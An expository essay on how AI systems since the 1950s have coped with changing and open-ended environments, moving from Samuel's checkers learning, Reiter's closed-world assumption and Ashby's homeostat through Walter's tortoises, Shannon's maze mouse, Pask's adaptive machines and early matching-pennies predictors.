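# AI systems in changing and open-ended environments since the 1950s, and what the record shows about general capability

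## What counts as a changing or open-ended environment

In artificial intelligence, a system's environment is everything outside it that it senses, acts on or competes with, including other players. An environment changes when, for example, a road closes or an opponent tries an unfamiliar opening. Engineers have built machines that adjust their behaviour to such changes since the late 1940s, but researchers still disagree about how significant this is.

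Some hold that machines have coped with changing environments since the 1950s. Their early evidence includes a checkers program that adjusted its play as it gained experience, which Arthur Samuel described in detail in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Others hold that AI has only ever worked where the rules stay fixed. In Fractal's interview *human decision making in the time of growing automation*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer distinguishes stable situations, where tomorrow will probably resemble today, from ill-defined ones full of uncertainty, and he places AI's successes in chess and Go among the stable situations. The episode notes of El Podcast call this his "stable world principle". Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024), describe game-playing programs as "adapted to a specific game, not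 adaptive to wider environments".

Both sides can be right, because "changing" covers very different things. In checkers, a new opponent is a change, and so is a new rule for how the pieces move. A program that easily handles the new opponent may fail completely under the new rule.

General capability means competence across many different tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human breadth of competence, but definitions differ. OpenAI defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued that generally intelligent machines already exist, and Daily Nous covered their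 claim in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI has historically meant flexibility across environments, which high benchmark scores do not establish.

### Five changes to a game of checkers

Very little in checkers can vary, so it is easy to see how a change affects a program. Players move men diagonally forward on 32 squares and capture by jumping. A man that reaches the far edge becomes a king, which can also move backward, and a player who cannot move loses. Samuel picked the game for its simplicity, and one of his conditions was that the rules be definite and known. He wrote that learning the rules could in principle be included, but that this was "a complication which might well be left until later".

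One part of an environment that can change is the opponent. Samuel's checkers program looked several moves ahead, assuming that the other player would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a weighted sum of features, such as piece advantage and mobility. If an opponent had an unfamiliar style, the score the program gave a position would differ from the score it computed a move later, and the program would adjust the weights to correct this. The board, moves and aim stayed the same, and Samuel had built the adjustment procedure in advance.

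A new starting position demands even less of a program. Samuel's program could begin from any arrangement of pieces, because it worked out the legal moves from whatever board the operator entered. The openings in its memory would lose their value, but the code would still work. A program that plays on unchanged has not adapted, if adaptation means a change in behaviour that restores or improves performance after the environment has changed. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe the same effect in a US defence research programme that tested AI agents with unannounced changes. Some agents with no means of adapting maintained their scores because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed.

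Samuel's checkers program required a player who could capture to do so. It enforced this on both sides by listing only captures whenever one was available and rejecting any opponent's move that broke the rule. If capturing became optional, the first sign would be an opponent declining a capture, and the program would refuse the move as an error, discarding its only evidence of the new rule. To adapt, a program would have to treat the "impossible" move as information and work out what had changed, such as whether everyone may decline captures, or only this player, or only kings. It would then have to rewrite its list of legal moves and probably relearn its weights, since traps that rely on forced captures would no longer work.

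Modern agents have trouble at the same points. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, divides adaptation into recognising a change, diagnosing which assumptions no longer hold and revising the strategy. Unannounced changes substantially reduced the agents' performance. The agents often observed the change but differed in how well they diagnosed it and responded. Telling them about the change restored much of the lost performance.

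Reversing the goal is a stranger change, because the board looks the same. Suppose the player who runs out of moves now wins. Samuel pointed out that his program would play this "give-away" game if the sign of one term, piece advantage, were reversed, and that learning would then only make it better at giving pieces away. But the experimenter has to reverse the sign, and Samuel counted that sign among the instructions that define the machine's task. The program also used its own scoring to determine when it was about to win or lose, so it could have played under the new goal for years without any sign that it was losing the games it scored as wins. To detect the switch, a program would need an outside report of who had won, and would have to give that report priority over its own scoring.

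Adding a new kind of piece would be an even deeper change. Samuel's program stored each position as four strings of bits, with one bit for every playing square. For the side to move, one string marked the pieces that could move forward and another marked those that could move backward. The other two strings did the same for the other side. A man therefore appeared in one string and a king in two. A piece that moved sideways would not fit any of these strings. The program could not represent such a piece, so it could not plan with it or learn its value, and any revision would have to start with the program's board format.

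From here on, "novelty" means a change that violates an assumption built into a system or learned by it. Most new opponents were not novel to Samuel's checkers program in this sense, but a rule change that made capturing optional would have been.

### Closed, changing, open-world and open-ended

An environment is closed when its objects, actions, rules and goals are fixed and listed in advance. Ordinary checkers is closed, and so is backgammon, because players know every possible dice roll even though they can't predict the next one.

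A changing environment is one in which something varies while the system is in use, whether or not the designer foresaw that kind of variation. An environment can be both closed and changing. Checkers played against different people, for example, has fixed rules but varying players. The two sides of the dispute disagree about the same program because defenders of the 1950s machines focus on the players, while critics such as Gigerenzer focus on the rules.

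In an open world, changes outside the designer's assumptions or the training data can occur without warning. Holder and colleagues also require the system to detect the change, characterise it and recover, with little time and little experience. They exclude settings in which the system can retrain from scratch or adapt over a long period. A checkers club that might make capturing optional on any evening would be an open world, though it has only one task.

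Samothrakis and colleagues offer a formal version called a game of Knightian uncertainty, after the economists' term for uncertainty whose probabilities nobody can calculate. In such a game, the transition function (what each action leads to), the rewards, and the sets of possible actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. One of their examples is an agent that has learned backgammon and must suddenly use the remaining pieces to play checkers, which it has never seen.

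An open-ended environment has no fixed list of situations, tasks or goals. A household is one example, because nobody can list everything the people in it may ask for. Samothrakis and colleagues observe that work on "open-ended" AI mostly assumes a series of fixed environments that do not differ dramatically, with agents whose behaviour grows more complicated. In economics, by contrast, openness refers to unexpected events with no statistical relationship to what happened before. A system can do well in environments that are open-ended in the machine-learning sense without ever facing such an event.

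### The closed-world assumption

Programs for closed environments can assume that a statement is false if their records do not show it to be true. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). In his example, if an airline database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

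The closed-world assumption adds not-P(c) to a database whenever the database does not allow a proof of P(c), where P is a property or relation and c is the named thing or things it applies to. Questions are then answered from the enlarged database. Reiter illustrates this with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The records state that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. For the question of who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because no record rules anyone out. The closed-world assumption gives c and d, which is what most people would answer. It also saves space, because the database stores only the four true teacher-student pairs and not the eight false ones.

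The method, however, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Reiter thought this was warranted in most applications, and it is for an airline timetable. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a robot has recorded only that a plate is in one of two fridges. It can prove neither location, so under the rule both are false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a class of simple logical statements that excludes such either-or facts.

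Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists a companion assumption called domain closure, which says that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. Checkers programs can safely rely on both assumptions, because a move missing from a complete list of legal moves is illegal and there are no pieces besides men and kings. Optional capturing breaks the closed-world assumption about moves, and the sideways piece breaks the matching assumption about kinds of piece.

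Both assumptions routinely fail in homes. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers the request "serve a heated chicken burger". The robot may not know where the burger is, whether it contains chicken, or how much time the microwave's "+" button adds. A planner that treats anything missing from its records as false would conclude that there is no burger and fail to find a plan. The paper's system instead marks each missing fact as true, false or unknown. A language model proposes guesses, such as that there may be a plate in the second fridge, and attaches conditions for checking them, such as standing at that fridge with its door open. The planner then includes these checks in its plan. The system only partly relaxes the closed-world assumption, because its designers chose in advance which kinds of fact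 the guesses cover (where objects are, what they are like, what actions do to them), and because it accepts a guess as true if no condition for checking it is given.

### Where the adapting happens

Suppose a checkers club makes capturing optional, and a month later the club's program is winning again. The wins alone are not enough to tell how it recovered. A programmer may have rewritten the list of legal moves. The developers may have collected thousands of games under the new rule, retrained the program on them and installed the new version. Or the program may have worked out the rule from its opponents' moves while it was still running, without help.

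When a programmer revises the code or a company retrains a model, people do the difficult work of noticing the change, deciding what it means and choosing a remedy. The updated program may be no better than its predecessor at handling the next unexpected change. Holder and colleagues put self-driving cars in this category because the fleet collects data, and the developers retrain the software and issue a new version. That can be excellent engineering, but it is evidence about the company as much as about the car. Only adaptation in the running system shows that the system itself copes, because no one else is noticing and fixing the problem.

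Even then, success is evidence only that a system can handle the kind of change it faced. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights after each move, but it would still have failed if the rules had changed to make capturing optional.

Retraining a system and running it have also become harder to tell apart. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) lists methods of test-time training, which update a model on the inputs it receives during use. One of them, TENT, adjusts only the settings that rescale signals inside the network, and does not need correct answers to learn from. Other agents place a language model in a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The notes can then change while the model stays the same. Both count as adaptation in the running system, provided that no person intervenes between the change in the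 environment and the system's recovery.

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that most proposals for testing intelligent machines, from the Turing test onward, measure a system only once and so miss how it adapts. They want tests of how fast a system learns, how much it retains, how far its knowledge transfers and how badly new learning interferes with old.

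*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is one attempt to measure learning as it happens. Its agents play text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately perverse, such as a game in which the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Each game runs over several episodes, with a score after each. Ten games repeat the same situation, and ten change what the agent sees while keeping the core rule, so an agent that has only memorised a winning sequence should fail. Because the core rule stays the same, the games test whether an agent can discover an unfamiliar rule, which is easier to set up than a test in which a familiar rule stops working halfway through.

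### Four questions to ask of any system

Claims that a machine adapted become much easier to compare once the same four questions have an answer:

1. What changed?
2. Did the designer foresee that kind of change?
3. Who or what did the adapting?
4. Did the competence carry over to another task?

The word "kind" matters in the second question. Samuel could not know who would play against his program, but he knew that people would, and that they play differently. The answer also depends on who set the test. Holder and colleagues note that the people who designed an agent have often also evaluated it, in which case the changes in the test were not truly unanticipated.

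The fourth question separates general capability from narrow adaptive performance, which is success within one task or with one foreseen kind of change. The answer depends on how far the new task is from the training task. Samothrakis and colleagues propose to train an agent on standard chess and test it first on close variations, such as Chess 960, which shuffles the starting position, or boards of another size. They would then test it on poker and backgammon, giving it perhaps five to ten demonstration games to learn from and no model of the new game to use in searching for good moves.

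## Machines that adjusted to their surroundings, 1948–1960

In March 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat, a machine that changed its own wiring when something disturbed it badly enough. He was trying to explain how a brain could be a mechanism and still learn behaviour that suits its surroundings, as a kitten learns how close to sit to a fire. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he hoped to show that a single principle could make a machine's behaviour "as adaptive as we please".

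Over the next decade, Grey Walter and Gordon Pask in England and Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories built machines that adjusted to a room, a maze or a person. They used mainly motors, valves (vacuum tubes) and relays (electrically operated switches). The machines had so few parts that we can say exactly what each one did when its surroundings changed.

### The homeostat

The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on how far the magnet had swung. The unit converted this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the swing and sent it through coils that pushed the magnets of the other three units. The current could also push the unit's own magnet.

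Each connection had a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these, the pushes cancelled any disturbance and all four magnets returned to the centre. With others, a small nudge grew into what Ashby called a runaway, in which the magnets swung away from the centre faster and faster.

Ashby let each unit take its settings from a rotating switch with 25 positions, rather than finding good settings by hand as an engineer normally would. He took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together offered 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved that unit's switch to its next position. The switch moved again every two or three seconds until the magnet came back, and then stayed where it was.

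So the machine had two feedback loops, which Di Paolo (2006) calls "double feedback". The magnets corrected small disturbances through the existing wiring, and the switches changed the wiring when that failed. The 45-degree limit represented the limits on what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities, such as temperature, that an animal must keep within bounds to survive. He pointed out that in an animal the changes have to begin before a variable reaches its fatal limit.

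A stable system returns to rest after a disturbance as long as its wiring is right. Ashby called a system ultrastable if it also changes its wiring whenever its variables pass their limits, and keeps the first wiring that holds them within those limits. His example was an autopilot connected the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft. An ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse until the aircraft crashed. An ultrastable one would also make the roll worse at first, but it would start trying other settings once the roll passed a limit.

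### Reversed connections and a glass fibre

In the simplest test, Ashby connected one unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the push that had centred the magnet now drove it away. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth restored stability. With two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second, and the switch settled on a position that cancelled this out by reversing the effect of the second on the first.

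Ashby also tested the machine with complications he thought of only after he had finished building it. In one test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable and went through several settings until it reached a stable one. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

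This is better evidence of adaptation than a test the designer had planned for. But Ashby did not need to foresee the fibre, because every disturbance made a magnet swing too far, and the homeostat always responded by moving the switch to its next position, without ever identifying the cause.

Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat could not avoid a danger in advance. If one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them all away from the centre, the machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because no limit would be crossed until the spring had gone off. It also had no memory of earlier successes. If it adapted to one environment, then to a second, and then returned to the first, it had to start the search again. It avoided this when Ashby alternated between the two environments while it was still searching, because only a setting that suited both would last.

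Ashby argued that some of these failures supported the homeostat, because animals fail in the same places. A stalking cat relies on its prey noticing nothing wrong until it is too late, and people who poison vermin make sure the first dose kills. The comparison is weak support, since any method that waits for trouble before changing course will fail when the first trouble is fatal. Ashby accepted that the loss of earlier learning was a clear difference from animals, since a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

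### Ashby's argument about search time

The homeostat kept a combination of settings only if that combination steadied the whole machine at once. Ashby worked out how long a larger machine would take to find such a combination. In this calculation, the machine has N parts and makes one trial a second. Each part has the same probability p of settling on any trial, whatever the others do.

If all the parts have to settle on the same trial, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself N times, or p<sup>N</sup>. The average wait is then (1/p)<sup>N</sup> trials. If each part instead keeps its setting once it has settled, and the next part then begins its search, each takes 1/p trials on average and the total is N/p. With p at one half, the results are:

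| Number of parts | All at once, (1/p)<sup>N</sup> | One after another, N/p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 20 | about 12 days | 40 seconds |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10<sup>291</sup> centuries | about 33 minutes |

The last row is Ashby's own example, but he printed 8 minutes where his formula gives 33. Faster hardware makes no practical difference to the middle column, where a machine running a billion times faster would still need about 3 × 10<sup>282</sup> centuries.

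The same arithmetic applies to a machine that needs one setting to suit many environments. Ashby supposed that a setting had a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that finding one for a single environment took a second. Finding one that suited three environments would then take about a minute and a half. Finding one for twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries, and Ashby considered even success at the millionth trial equivalent to failure.

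A large system therefore has to keep its partial successes, which it can do only if adjusting one part does not upset the others. Ashby's example was a learner driver who can keep a car in its lane until he has to change gear. A system of fully independent parts adapts quickly but cannot handle problems whose parts interact, while a fully connected system can represent those problems but cannot find solutions in time. Ashby spent the rest of the book on systems in between, where many variables stay constant for long periods and temporarily divide the system into nearly separate parts.

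The argument also shows a drawback to one of the homeostat's attractions, how little its designer had to specify. Ashby estimated that a designer would have to set at least a thousand values correctly to stabilise an ordinary system with a thousand variables, but would need to specify only about six things if the system were ultrastable. The machine has to search for whatever the designer leaves out. Much later, Battle simulated the original design inside a robot in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* and found that adding units made the search take longer.

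### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, compared the homeostat to a fireside cat that stirs only when disturbed, then finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. His own machines, small wheeled robots that he started building in 1948, kept moving. They were known as tortoises because of their shells. Each of the first two, Elmer and Elsie, had a photocell, two valves, separate motors for driving and steering, and a switch that closed when something touched the shell.

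The photocell turned with the front wheel. In the dark the steering motor ran continuously, so the tortoise wandered in loops while the photocell swept the room. When the photocell faced a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise headed roughly towards it. Close to a lamp the light became too strong, so the steering started again and the tortoise veered off. If the shell hit an obstacle, the touch switch made the circuit oscillate, and the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was free.

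A table leg and a visitor's foot closed the same switch in Walter's tortoise, so he did not have to list the furniture in advance. But rearranging the room changed nothing inside the tortoise, just as starting from a new position changed nothing in Samuel's checkers program. Rodney Brooks's robots later used similarly direct links between sensors and motors.

Walter also reported that a tortoise carrying a lamp flickered and jigged in front of a mirror, and he suggested that people might accept the same behavior in an animal as a sign of self-awareness. The wiring can explain it more simply. The lamp went out whenever the photocell detected enough light, so its reflection kept switching it off, and it came back on once the reflection was gone.

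Walter also described tortoises returning to a lit hutch to recharge. As the battery ran down, he said, the circuit became less sensitive and a bright lamp no longer repelled them. One original tortoise survived in his son's cellar, but it became a poor test of this claim in 1985, when Brunel University replaced its lead-acid battery with holders for ordinary cells. Owen Holland of the University of the West of England began tracing the machine only after this change, in the 1990s.

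A later tortoise, CORA, could learn to respond to a whistle. According to the picture gallery *W. Grey Walter Tortoises*, CORA at one stage had two added circuits, each tuned to a different note of a police whistle. Sounding both notes together produced what Walter called a neurosis. He cured it himself by cutting out the circuits, which removed CORA's ability to learn and turned it back into Elsie.

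### Shannon's maze-solving mouse

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a maze-solving machine that could remember where it had been. Sugimoto's *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* describes two versions that Shannon built from relays and switches in the early 1950s, each for mazes of five squares by five. Futility Closet's *Shannon's Mouse* (2018) explains that the mouse in the famous version, Theseus, was a bar magnet on three wheels with copper whiskers, pulled along by an electromagnet under the floor. The relays handled all the memory and control.

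A longer essay, also called *Shannon's Mouse*, describes the method using a letter Shannon wrote in 1951. While exploring, the mouse tried the exits of each square in a fixed order, and relays stored the direction in which it had last left that square. Once the mouse reached the goal, the stored directions led there from any square it had visited.

If the mouse last left square A for square B, it must have left B later still, unless B was the goal. Each stored direction therefore leads either to the goal or to a square with a later exit, so the mouse cannot go round in a circle. The directions also avoid dead ends, because the final exit from a junction is the one that led onwards. Photographs from Life magazine in 1952, reproduced on the web page *1952*, show a winding first run and then a direct second run.

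If someone moved a wall into its path, Shannon's mouse, Theseus, would run into the wall, start exploring again and overwrite the old directions. *Mighty Mouse*, in MIT Technology Review, describes a 1952 Bell Laboratories film in which Shannon tells viewers that the walls can be rearranged freely and that Theseus has to learn the new layout. But the mouse searched again only when its old route failed, so if removing a wall opened a shortcut, it would keep using the old route.

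Popular Science ran the headline "This Mouse Is Smarter Than You Are", which BRG's *Nervous System* calls inaccurate. Sugimoto found that Bell Laboratories originally treated the machines as experiments in telephone switching, especially for memory units, and that people only gradually saw a wider meaning in them. SNARC, a neural network that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds began building in 1951 from about 400 valves, learned from its mistakes by a very different method. MIT Technology Review's *Of Mice, Men, and Computers* points out that it too could only solve a maze.

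### Pask's machines for performers and learners

Gordon Pask wanted machines to adjust to people, who are harder to predict than fixed obstacles because they change in response to the machine. In 1953 he built the first version of Musicolour, a light show controlled by live music. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, describes how a microphone sent sound signals to as many as eight filters, which picked out features such as pitch, attack and rhythm. When a filter's output rose above a threshold, the machine projected a visual pattern.

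The thresholds moved towards the average level of the sound, so a long note in one pitch range gradually stopped having any effect. Each filter had eight settings, which determined both what it responded to and which pattern it selected. The machine tended to select settings that made a filter's output differ from the others' and settings that it had not used for some time. If the music became repetitive, the links between sound and light began to shift, and the performer had to play something different to keep control of them.

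Pask called Musicolour "eminently trainable" and wrote that an experienced performer "conceives the machine as an extension of himself". His evidence came from performances and studies he described as rough and ready. Dancers responded to the lights in a small London club, but Musicolour became "another fancy lighting effect" in a ballroom that held several thousand people. Pask and his partner Robin McKinnon-Wood shelved it in 1957 and turned to teaching machines.

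Their best-known teaching machine, SAKI (the self-adaptive keyboard instructor), trained people to use a key punch, a one-handed keyboard that made holes in cards for data processing. Hack Education (2015) notes that employers needed many key punch operators, most of them women. SAKI displayed four lines of 24 characters, along with lights that showed which key to press. At first the lights were bright and the pace slow. For each item, the machine stored the speed of the learner's correct responses as a charge on a capacitor. It then repeated the line on which she had been slowest, with dimmer, briefer lights and less time for the items she had mastered.

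A prototype had adjusted the difficulty of a whole line at once, according to the learner's average. Her performance swung as the task became too hard, then too easy. Pask's team fixed this by adjusting each item separately, so an item that had become easy no longer had to change because another was still hard. The remedy was similar to Ashby's, although the problem was different because the prototype was not searching at random.

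Pask and McKinnon-Wood claimed in Time's *Science* section that such machines could observe each pupil's habits in detail, which only extremely good teachers could do. In *Adaptive Teaching Machines*, I. Lake of the firm Cybernetic Developments criticised the fixed programmes associated with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which led students through small steps. Lake argued that no training programme could be efficient unless it included ways of resolving the student's difficulties.

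SAKI became a product, and teachingmachin.es (2018) lists it at $3,000. The management theorist Stafford Beer called it "possibly the first truly cybernetic device" to go beyond a toy and reach the market as a useful machine. But Beer worked closely with Pask, and his praise does not measure how much faster people learned.

### The four questions

| Machine | What changed? | Did the builder foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
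|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Connections and constraints on the magnets | Reversals, yes; the glass fibre, no | The machine, by random search | No; it even lost earlier solutions |
| Tortoises | Lights and obstacles | Yes | Fixed circuits reacted; CORA also learned signals | No |
| Theseus | Walls | Yes | The machine, by exploring again | No |
| Musicolour | The performer's playing | Yes | The machine and the performer | No |
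| SAKI | The learner's skill | Yes | The machine and the learner | No |

Apart from CORA's cure, these machines dealt with real disturbances without anyone stepping in to repair them. The glass fibre is the strongest case, because nobody had planned for it or chosen the settings that overcame it. Ashby (1956) concluded more generally that a machine that uses information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in. The homeostat did this in a limited sense, but its settings still came from a list that Ashby had wired in, and he had chosen the angle of a magnet as the test of success.

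The other builders made similar choices when they decided what a machine could sense and alter. Theseus could learn any arrangement of walls in its grid because Shannon had given it a place to store one direction for each square. The mouse could not have learned that a gap in the wall opened only on every second visit, however often it ran into the closed gap, because it had nowhere to record that pattern.

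## Programs that adjusted to their opponents, 1953–1970

In the early 1950s Shannon's colleague David Hagelbarger built a relay machine that could record simple patterns in a human player's choices. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), he suggested that a computer "capable of adjusting itself to a changing environment" might be useful, especially to telephone companies, whose many customers have changing needs.

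SEER played matching pennies. The player and the machine each chose heads or tails in secret, and the machine won if the choices matched. The rules never changed, so the machine only had to learn how the player behaved.

### Predicting a player's next choice

In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) reconstructed SEER and a simpler machine by Shannon from the original papers. SEER distinguished eight situations by whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or switched its own choice, and whether it had won the last play. Each situation had a counter, ranging from −3 to +3, that went up by one whenever repeating would have won and down by one whenever switching would have won.

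SEER also stored the results of its last two plays in each situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

Shannon described his version in a March 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). The machine looked for "certain types of patterns in the behavior of its human opponent". It used the same eight situations, seen from the player's side, and for each one stored only what the player had done the last two times. If the player had repeated both times, or switched both times, the machine predicted that the player would do so again, and otherwise it guessed.

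Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays as SEER and dropped an outdated prediction sooner. When a player reversed a habit, it started guessing after one contrary play and adopted the new prediction after a second. A SEER counter at +3 needed four contrary plays to change sign, although SEER would often start guessing before that. Hagelbarger reported that the two machines played several thousand games through an umpire machine and that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, which he credited to its "agility". Breazu and colleagues simulated ten contests of 200 plays, and Shannon's machine won all ten, by an average of 113 to 87. SEER had led three of them after 50 plays, when both machines still had few plays to base predictions on.

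Breazu and colleagues also write that both machines usually beat people. The likely reason is that people find it extremely hard to produce a random sequence, which is the explanation Satat gives in *Mind Reader* for his own version of the game.

No such machine can gain an advantage over a player who chooses at random. Suppose she tosses a fair coin for each choice, and the machine guesses heads with probability q. The chance of a match is q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½, which is ½ whatever q is. Past tosses don't help the machine, because they have no effect on the next one, though it may still have a lucky run. But a player who chooses this way can't exploit the machine either. In a passage quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon contrasted the mathematician John von Neumann's analysis of the game with Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", in which a player wins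 by working out how his opponent thinks, and placed his own machine closer to Poe.

A player who knew Shannon's rule could win three plays in four on average, compared with half by choosing at random. Once she had repeated her choice twice in some situation, the machine was certain to predict a third repeat there, so she could switch and win. Her record for that situation would then be mixed, and the machine would guess the next time it arose. If she switched again, she would have an even chance of winning, and her last two choices there would both be switches. The machine would then predict another switch, so she could repeat and be certain to win. Although the machine updated its data during a game, it could not counter this strategy because its rule for using the data was fixed.

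Its memory was also short. Breazu and colleagues wrote a third predictor that searched the whole game for earlier stretches of up to five plays that matched the most recent ones. This predictor beat both older machines by about 113 to 87 over 200 plays.

### How Samuel's program chose a move

Samuel, who worked at IBM, had his first checkers program running in 1952. In 1955 he completed a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. Nothing in checkers is hidden, so in principle a program could work out perfect play without knowing anything about its opponent. But Samuel estimated that exploring the game fully would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

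The program therefore looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and worked backwards. Suppose one move allows the opponent two replies, worth +8 and −5 to the program, and another allows replies worth +2 and +3. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the program scores the first move at −5 and the second at +2, and plays the second. This procedure is called minimax because one side maximises the score and the other minimises it.

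The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It looked further, up to a limit of 20, when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

Samuel called the program's weighted sum of features a polynomial, with each weighted feature as a term. Piece advantage dominated the sum, with a king worth one and a half men. Samuel tested two ways for the program to improve its play, one that stored positions and another that changed the weights.

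### Learning by storing positions

In rote learning, the program saved every position it met in play, along with the score from its look-ahead. If a later look-ahead reached a saved position three moves down, the program used the saved score, which was itself based on looking three moves further. The new score therefore reflected six moves of look-ahead, though the program had searched only three. It could then save that score and use it the same way in later games.

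Some of Samuel's early attempts at learning failed because the program had no way to pick out the moves that made progress toward a win. Two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move appeared to win. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for each move that the program carried it back. The program then chose near wins over distant ones and distant losses over near ones.

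Memory was scarce, so the program also deleted saved positions once they passed a fixed age. A position's age went up by one at regular intervals and was halved whenever the program used that position.

Samuel's checkers program played against itself and many people, including several checker masters, and followed games from books. By 1959 its tape held about 53,000 positions. It played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved, because those positions are too varied to recur often. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

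### Learning by changing the weights

Samuel's second method, learning by generalization, needed no library of positions. The score now combined piece advantage with 16 other terms, which the program selected from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. The list included control of the back row and threats to fork two pieces, and some of its terms combined two simpler ones.

In self-play the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after each move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel wanted this large change because Alpha could get stuck with weights that no small change would improve, even though much better ones existed.

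Alpha could check its scoring only against its own scores. Samuel made this useful by treating a score as more trustworthy when it came from further ahead in the game. Alpha saved its score for a position, made its move, and after the reply scored the new position with a full look-ahead. Delta was the later score minus the earlier one. A negative delta suggested that the earlier score had been too optimistic, so the terms that had lowered it should have more weight.

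The program kept a correlation figure, C, for each term, to record how often the sign of the term's contribution had matched the sign of delta. The update can be written as

C<sub>new</sub> = C<sub>old</sub> + (s − C<sub>old</sub>)/N

where s is +1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so that single moves gradually mattered less.

Suppose Alpha scored a position at +20, and its next look-ahead gave +8. Delta is −12. Mobility had contributed −4 to the first score and centre control +6, and both have a C of 0.20. With N at 16, the updates are:

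- Mobility (signs matched): 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25
- Centre control (signs differed): 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.125

The program then turned these figures into weights. It gave the term with the highest C a fixed maximum weight. For each other term, it divided the highest C by that term's C, rounded the result down to a whole number n, and set the weight to the maximum divided by 2<sup>n</sup>. Suppose the leading term has a C of 0.48, which stays the same because the term contributed nothing to this score. Before the update, mobility and centre control each had a ratio of 0.48/0.20 = 2.4, and so a quarter of the maximum weight. After it, mobility's ratio is 1.92, so its weight rises to half the maximum. Centre control's ratio is 3.84, so its weight drops to an eighth.

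Samuel's program doubled the correction if the balance of pieces had changed, and quadrupled it if delta was large enough to mean an almost certain win or loss. It ignored very small deltas. If a term's C became negative, the program reversed the sign of that term's weight.

It also replaced weak terms. After every move, the active term with the lowest C received a mark. A term with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it.

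### Twenty-eight games and four repairs

Samuel started the first test series with an arbitrary choice of terms, all equally weighted. Alpha and Beta played 28 games, which Samuel reported in groups of seven:

| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes of leading term | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | At least 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | At least 8 | Improving, but still rather bad |
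| 15–21 | 5–2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2–5 | At least 4 | "A better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results when the program was playing its best. Beta kept receiving Alpha's improvements, which helps explain this. The verdicts in the last column are better evidence of progress, but they came from observers rather than a standard test.

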